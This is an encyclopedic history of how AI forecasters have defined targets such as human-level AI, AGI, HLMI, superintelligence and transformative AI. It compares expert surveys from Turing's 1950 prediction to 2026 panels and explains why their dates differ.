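# History of AI forecasting targets: from human-level AI to AGI, transformative AI and superintelligence

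## Human-level AI and the naming of AGI, 1950 to 2011

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict when machines will reach a stated level of ability, most often the level at which they match people. Alan Turing published a dated prediction in 1950, five years before John McCarthy and three colleagues gave the field its name in a proposal for a summer of research on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. For decades afterwards, forecasters tried to predict human-level AI, a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual work, but they never agreed on a test for it. In the 2000s, a small group of researchers who wanted to pursue that goal directly began to call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. More names with overlapping but different meanings followed, so anyone comparing a forecast from 1970 with one from 2009 first needs to check whether both refer to the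 same event.

### The parts of a forecast

A forecasting target is the event whose date or probability a forecast gives, together with the test for whether it has happened. The target must specify a threshold for how good the machine has to be, and at what. The test must be an observation that would settle whether a machine has crossed that threshold. Winning the world chess title is a good test, unlike "thinks like a person". The target must also specify either feasibility, meaning that a machine could do the work, or adoption, meaning that people use it to do the work. A lorry that can drive itself across a continent meets a feasibility target on its first successful run, but meeting an adoption target might take decades longer, while laws and insurance adapt and old lorries are retired.

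Forecasters usually report a median date, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster whose median date is 2040 therefore also sees a 50% chance that it won't have happened by then.

One rule governs comparisons between targets. Suppose that event A cannot happen unless event B has happened. Then every future in which A arrives by a given year is also a future in which B has arrived by that year, so

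P(A by year *t*) ≤ P(B by year *t*).

A's median date therefore cannot be earlier than B's, because in the year when A reaches 50%, B must already stand at 50% or more. Take an invented forecaster who thinks about Mars:

| Event | By 2040 | By 2045 | By 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: a crew lands on Mars | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| A: a crew lands on Mars and returns to Earth | 15% | 35% | 50% |

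The median dates are 2045 for the landing and 2050 for the round trip. A forecaster who gave 2040 as the median for the round trip without changing the first row would contradict herself, because she would be giving a 50% chance to a round trip by 2040 but only a 30% chance to a landing by then.

The rule applies only when the same person or group answers both questions. Two people's answers can break it when combined without either person being incoherent. The rule covers feasibility and adoption, where the adoption date cannot be earlier because nobody can put a machine to work at something it cannot do. A person who says 2045 and a person who says 2050 may not disagree, since the first may mean feasibility and the second adoption.

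### Dated predictions, 1950 to 1973

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to programme computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This feasibility target included a test, a threshold and a date, and few forecasts in the next half-century were as complete.

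Turing also specified the computers' storage capacity, about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. This was about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer of the day. Ordinary desktop machines reached it before 2000, but conversational ability took longer. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* that computers were "still a long way from passing the Turing Test", though he thought Turing's predictions read very well in hindsight. Today's chatbots easily hold five-minute conversations, so Turing's error now looks like one of timing. In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

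Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, set shorter deadlines in a lecture that Simon delivered in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their predictions. Within ten years, a digital computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Only the chess prediction has an indisputable test, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Whether a theorem is "important" or a piece of music has "considerable" aesthetic value is a matter of judgment. Simon never withdrew the list. In the emails between Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called it "a highly successful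 exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make the same predictions again, for the same reasons.

The same lecture included a broader, undated claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle every range of problem to which people had applied their minds. Simon made a similar claim with a date in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a man can do. This was again a claim about feasibility, and by 1985 it had failed on any reading. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about thirty years and judges his prediction clearly overoptimistic. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach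 quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. No such machine had appeared by 1978, and Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

A 1972 poll fits badly with the familiar story, drawn from these quotations, that early researchers were absurdly optimistic. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reported answers from sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level", and the graph of their answers has only five points: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the corresponding figures as percentages: 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. Those add up to 62, which suggests that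 they are numbers of people. If so, 44 of 62 respondents thought human-level AI was at least fifty years away, and the median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this was further off than the median in almost every later survey, where respondents typically put human-level AI thirty to forty years ahead. The coarse scale may account for some of the gap, since a person who thought thirty-five years likely had to round up or down. It doesn't undermine Grace's larger point that people who publish predictions lean towards exciting ones, whereas a poll also collects the views of colleagues who would never have published any. Eighteen of Michie's respondents were wrong by 1992. The nineteen forecasts of fifty years came due in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and whether they were right depends on what "adult human level" requires.

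### Patterns in past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic attempt to learn from this record. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and gathered 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year at which a probability forecast reached 50%, and the median expert's date for a group of experts.

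Some of the predictions concerned machines somewhat below human level, and others concerned superintelligence, a concept that developed from the "ultraintelligent machine" I. J. Good described in 1965. Armstrong entered those dates unchanged. By the implication rule, a person's date for superintelligence should be no earlier than their date for human-level AI, and their date for partial AI should be no later, so the errors run in opposite directions. Armstrong and Sotala counted roughly equal numbers of the two kinds of prediction and hoped the errors would cancel. Their chart of "human-level AI" forecasts therefore mixes several targets.

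Armstrong and Sotala used the predictions to test two common beliefs about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy could be estimated fell within five years of it. The second is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, soon enough to matter but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. The data fit this belief better. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from amateurs. They had reason to expect this, because people develop good judgment when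 they get quick feedback on their guesses, and AI forecasters get none.

The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet has a column for how each forecaster arrived at a date, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. "Expert authority" is one of eight possible entries in that column, and exactly 62 predictions have it. An AI researcher who argued from a model of computer speeds would therefore be counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions would be counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and others appear in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error, attributed it to a miscommunication about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find it only because the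 data were public.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with the forecasters sorted by what they did for a living:

| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers chose a date in the nearer range twice as often as other AI researchers did, and four times as often as the mixed remainder. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse, but still saw a tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except the mixed remainder. The data therefore still weakly support the clustering, but no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference. They don't show whether AGI researchers chose early dates because they knew more. Researchers at AI Impacts, the forecasting research project where Grace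 published the correction, suspect selection bias, with optimists more likely to enter the field and optimistic dates more likely to be published. They still regard AI predictions as fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds. The collection also has only about a dozen predictions from before 1980, the period where the folklore is strongest, and Michie's entire poll counts as one of them.

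### Jobs as a yardstick

One problem with these forecasts was that "human-level" did not specify anything to measure. In *AI Magazine* in 2005, Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher and one of the field's early leaders, proposed what he called the employment test. He argued that if a machine had human-level intelligence, it should be possible to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. Progress towards human-level AI would be measured by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably, which can rise year by year, whereas Turing's game gives only a pass or a fail. In lecture slides comparing the two tests, Nilsson listed sample occupations, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

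Nilsson's list of jobs includes a cleaner, so his test covers physical work and requires capable robots. Simon's 1957 claim, by contrast, concerned mental problems, and Turing had designed his game to exclude physical abilities. A machine that can do nearly every job can also do nearly every desk job, so Nilsson's employment test should have a later median forecast date than a test of desk work alone, although both are called "human-level AI". Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn a job as a person does, rather than a special machine for each occupation, but his measure alone does not distinguish between the two. It also leaves open whether to count occupations or the people employed in them, a difficulty Müller and Bostrom faced a few years later when they wrote a survey question about "most human professions". Nilsson was clear, however, that the test measures what machines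 could do, whether or not anyone uses them for that work.

### How "AGI" got its name

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had described a similar test in 1997, though Nilsson may never have seen it. In an article on nanotechnology and international security, Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for AI that was at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, could learn about the world in general and reason from what it learned, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He was writing about the arms race that new technologies might set off, so what mattered to him was that a state could use such systems in place of people. They did not have to resemble a brain or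 be conscious.

Few people adopted the phrase, and those who popularized it came up with it independently. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not enthusiastic about it but preferred it to the other suggestions. A few years later, someone told him about Gubrud's article.

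Accounts differ on who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" and when the book of that name was published. The entrepreneur Peter Voss, who wrote one of its chapters, says he coined the term with Legg and Goertzel. In his own account, Goertzel credits Legg and does not mention Voss. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while Wang (2007), in an online introduction with the same title, gives 2006. Most citations give 2007.

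The editors could have used "strong AI", which Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", insults the builders of systems such as Deep Blue, which was strong at chess. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" avoided both problems and recalled the "general intelligence", or *g* factor, that psychologists infer from IQ tests.

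*Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* recounts that at a meeting on Lake Como in 1972, Michie and nine others still used "AI" and "machine intelligence" interchangeably for machines with human-comparable intelligence. According to Wang, most researchers turned to special-purpose programs for particular problems during the 1970s and 1980s but kept the label "AI". Many in the new group saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from that work. The group held a workshop for around forty people in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008.

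Early users of the term AGI did not agree on a definition. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI needs only "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", rather than the ability to solve every problem. Their definition describes a capacity to learn, while Gubrud's describes the ability to take over a human's job. A system could in principle meet just one of these definitions, because it could learn very well but not yet have been taught anything, or replace people competently without learning anything new. The new name also came without a test, so Wang treats any claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a certain year, as personal opinion. The AI companies later wrote their own definitions.

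### Four milestones in 2009

At the group's second conference, AGI-09, held in Washington in March 2009, three researchers asked participants for dates without settling on a definition of AGI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, used four milestones instead of a single event. For each milestone, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they put the probability at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. The median best guesses are listed below. Müller and Bostrom report the first three, and the last comes from *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

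| Milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- |
| Passing a third-grade school exam (age about nine) | 2030 |
| Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Doing Nobel-quality science | 2045 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 |

Behind the table stand 21 people. As Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, describe them, eleven were academics, six of those PhD students, and most of the others worked in companies or independent research groups; there was also a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. They had also paid to attend a conference on building AGI, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that such a sample probably leans towards early dates. Even so, their uncertainty was wide. For the Turing test the median respondent put the 10% point at 2020 and the 90% point at 2075. An imaginary research budget of $100 billion a year moved the dates by only a few years,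 partly because several respondents thought that the money would attract the wrong people. (A typo turned the sum into $1 billion on some of the forms.)

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or tie for last. They disagreed about the order of the other milestones because they disagreed about which achievements imply which others. One argued that a machine able to pass the Turing test needs all the intelligence of one capable of Nobel-winning work and must also fake human quirks and lapses. If so, machines could not pass the Turing test before they could do Nobel-winning work. The group's median date for the Turing test was nevertheless five years earlier, so many of the others must have had an easier test in mind, perhaps an ordinary social conversation. The organisers had told respondents who asked to assume an hour-long conversation, not Turing's five minutes,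 because chatbots might game the shorter test.

Another respondent thought that a machine might pass the third-grade exam first, through "advances in natural language processing", without anyone building one as intelligent as a nine-year-old. Language models have since passed far harder exams, years before the median forecast of 2030, and people still disagree about how much intelligence this shows.

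Goertzel and colleagues saw broad agreement between their results and an earlier poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, but the figures give little support for this. Of the 123 people who answered at AI@50, 41% thought it would take more than fifty years before machines could simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning, and another 41% answered "never". Few of them specialised in AGI, which would explain some of the difference between the two polls. Their question was also harder, since a machine can do Nobel-quality science without simulating every aspect of a human mind. No group answered both questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the wording.

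## Superintelligence and the expert surveys, from 1965

Most early forecasters treated human-level AI as the endpoint, but the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, considered what could follow it. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's view that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which puts his median date at 2000 or earlier.

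### Human level as a point on the way

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the last thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probabilities, so the range doesn't provide a median date. His target was also wider than Good's, because superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, a large network together with its users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. A forecaster should give a date for this wider target at least as early as for AI alone.

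Vinge relied mainly on the steady growth of computing power, but admitted that nobody knew how much a mind requires. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if they were right, the event might never happen.

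In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example. He then put numbers to the hardware argument by estimating the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5 × 10³ synapses, and each synapse carries about 100 signals a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, by comparing the retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job.

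The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom offered a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012. He concluded that there was a case for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the twenty-first century.

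The hardware arrived on schedule, with IBM's Blue Gene/L passing Moravec's figure by October 2005. Bostrom noted at the time that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had meant only to outline the case *for* an early date, and that all things considered he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. His median date was therefore later than 2033, although a reader of the original abstract could easily have taken that year as his forecast.

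Bostrom had several reasons to think AI would not stop at human level. A human-level AI would think twice as fast on a computer twice as fast, even with no new software. Developers could copy a skill from one AI to another without repeating the training. AIs could help build better AIs, and investors would have much more reason to pay for improvements. The argument from speed is the weakest of these. Vinge had already asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. Copying and AI-assisted research don't have this weakness, because they could add abilities as well as speed.

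Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared AI progress to a train that would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. By then he was defining superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". The word "virtually" makes this an easier target than Good's, since a machine that was very bad at one human skill could still qualify. If he is right, human-level AI is still worth forecasting, but mostly as a warning of superintelligence, and forecasters also need to estimate how long the step from one to the other would take.

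### Two questions in place of one

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller put both questions to experts in 2012 and 2013. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which would have linked the questionnaire to particular groups, and "human-level", which they thought provoked resistance. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", though one expert replied that he could not say what a typical human was.

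They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The groups were participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences at Oxford in 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living AI authors. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. The table gives the median answers.

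| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups all gave 2048 or 2050. Some people refused to take part because they rejected the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply were more sceptical. The averages also exclude answers of "never", which made up 4% of answers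 for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

Respondents also estimated how likely it was, assuming HLMI exists, that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The median respondent gave 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%, and the AGI group 15% and 90%. Someone who accepted the overall medians of 50% for HLMI by 2040 and 75% for superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, and thought the delay would be the same whenever HLMI arrived, would put at least 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% on superintelligence by 2070.

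Bostrom thought his respondents were too confident that HLMI would arrive by 2075, but he expected superintelligence to follow it sooner than they did. Asking only for the date of superintelligence would have hidden these disagreements, because a later HLMI and a shorter gap can give the same date.

### All tasks and all occupations

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and several colleagues reused the name HLMI for larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but changed its meaning. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Müller and Bostrom had asked about *most* professions, at the level of a *typical* human, and had not mentioned cost. A machine that meets the new definition also meets the old one, so the new HLMI can't arrive before the old one.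 Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 and Grace's 2016 respondents gave 2061, but these dates are for different events, so the difference doesn't by itself show growing pessimism.

Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), which they defined as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable". They counted an occupation as fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". For both targets, they told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

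In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues took part, 15% of those invited. The HLMI question was answered by 1,714 of them and the FAOL question by 774. Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. This differs from Müller and Bostrom's median. A minority who expect HLMI centuries from now will lower an averaged curve in every year but barely move a median.

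| Survey | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The respondents put HLMI 69 years before FAOL, which is the wrong order. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or close to it, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. By the implication rule, HLMI should then come no earlier than FAOL. The same is true of the averaged forecasts, because an inequality that holds for each person's probabilities also holds for their mean. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, since Grace and colleagues generally gave variants of a question to different people. But they chose the people for each variant at random, and two large random groups should hold much the same views on average.

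Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it is a framing effect. Respondents may also have seen less of a connection between tasks and occupations than the definitions suggest. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would make HLMI look somewhat nearer, but hardly by 69 years. The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has been thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

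Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This suggests that the FAOL date is the outlier, although a researcher's own area may be easier to automate than surgery.

Even for a single target, the date depended on how the survey asked for it. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each. HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) in the first group and after 34 years (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. If the furthest fixed year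 was 50 years ahead, the FAOL date of 2116 comes partly from extending the fitted curves past any year that half the respondents were asked about.

The HLMI date came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 17-year framing effect is larger, but it does not explain this change because both surveys used the two framings and near-identical questions. The 2023 survey also invited researchers from four more venues, but respondents who had published at the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and this is about as clear a case as the expert surveys offer of a date that moved because the evidence changed. The average date for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, came forward by only one year.

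The 2023 respondents were also cautious about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75%, but counting from a weaker HLMI that only had to match a typical person in most professions. The median 2023 respondent thought a version of Good's argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In that version, AI takes over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years.

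### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, used the term HLMI again in a forecasting survey at the turn of 2024–25. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the median date as 2030 and describes HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. But Epoch AI, a research institute, quotes the survey's definition as "every task" and adds that this seemingly includes robotics, which would make it the same target Grace and colleagues used. If so, the seventeen-year gap between 2030 and 2047 comes from who answered and when, rather than from the question. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

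These respondents also predicted AI's scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and the median forecast was close on most of them. The AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading of this result would put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about equally well, so the scores aren't evidence for an early date over a later one.

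The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) replaced "every task" with thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast agreement that such a system exists, rather than its arrival directly. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, and then the year in which this would happen if it did.

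The median expert gave 80%. The median year was 2050, and the Institute's heading gives this as the date by which experts expect AGI. But 2050 applies only to the futures in which the panel agrees before 2100. To get an overall probability, each conditional figure has to be multiplied by 0.8:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
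| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability passes 50% around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This figure is approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three panellists give 95%, 80% and 60% for agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, 30%, 90% and 50% for agreement by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the panellists' own overall figures for 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 30%, with a median of 30%. The panel's superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80% for agreement before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

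LEAP's AGI is an easier target than Grace's HLMI in most respects. It excludes physical work, and the machine can fail a tenth of the tasks and cost up to five times as much as a person. Its forecast date should therefore be earlier, but it is about ten years later, even though the survey was taken two and a half years further into the AI boom. This may be entirely because the two surveys asked different people. The requirement that a majority of experts agree AGI exists could also add years, since they might not agree until well after it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute did at least ask for a probability here. In an earlier question, it had asked what percentage of the panel would later pick a given scenario. It revised its report after critics objected that this percentage is not the scenario's probability, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

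AI had nearly reached one of LEAP's short-range forecasts before the survey closed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

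All of these surveys also predate the AI results of autumn 2026. Grace's respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems have now solved several such problems. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, takes forecasts continuously, so its figures of 26 October 2026 reflect at least part of that autumn. On that date, its forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI.

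Both Metaculus questions define success by a list of tests. A weakly general system must pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play. A general system must pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions across many subjects and on programming problems. The model car is the only physical task, and neither list requires a machine to do a job at a competitive cost, so one would expect dates well before those of Grace's respondents. The criteria have not changed, but Grace and colleagues report that Metaculus's median year for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

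Metaculus also asks Müller and Bostrom's question about the delay before superintelligence, but counts from weakly general AI. The median answer from its 357 forecasters is 28 months, with a range from about 8 months to almost 10 years. Added to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI. The forecasts may still be consistent, because medians from different groups don't add exactly, and a machine could perhaps be superintelligent without being able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

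## Transformative AI and research automation, from 2016

Human-level AI, HLMI and superintelligence are all defined by comparing a machine with people. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), proposed a target that compares the effects of AI with events in history. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky chose these revolutions because they were the most significant developments he could think of, and Open Philanthropy chose causes partly by how many people a development would affect and how deeply.

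This left a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer definition. AI counts as transformative if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.
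- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-based technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The job-based description is a feasibility target, much like Nilsson's employment test with a limit on cost. The other two depend partly on what happens to the world afterwards. Karnofsky accepted that neither the short nor the long definition strictly implies the other, but thought anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one.

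### A lower bar than HLMI

Karnofsky considered TAI "for the most part" less restrictive than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, which can carry out most professions, would probably meet his job-based test for TAI. But a system could be transformative without being HLMI. One that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did while being useless at most jobs. Karnofsky included the qualifier "for the most part" because some systems could meet the other definitions without being transformative. Müller and Bostrom set no limit on cost, for example, so a machine that did every job at a thousand times the human wage would be HLMI but would fail his job-based test.

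If those gaps are set aside, the implication rule makes TAI by a given year at least as probable as HLMI by that year, so Karnofsky could use an HLMI survey to support a minimum probability for TAI. He used the answers of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, who gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean). Both dates fell within twenty years of 2016, so anyone who trusted these experts should have given TAI at least a 10% chance by 2036.

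Karnofsky trusted these answers only moderately, because he suspected that the respondents had given them off the cuff and had not allowed for the rush of researchers and money into the field. He put more weight on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers who were also close friends. They were working with three colleagues to list the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list did not look especially long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Their combined views also pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

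He concluded that TAI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. By comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat over the same period. He did not give a median date for TAI. He admitted that his friends were not a representative sample and that readers who had not heard the discussions had little reason to be convinced.

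### Three problems with a target defined by its effects

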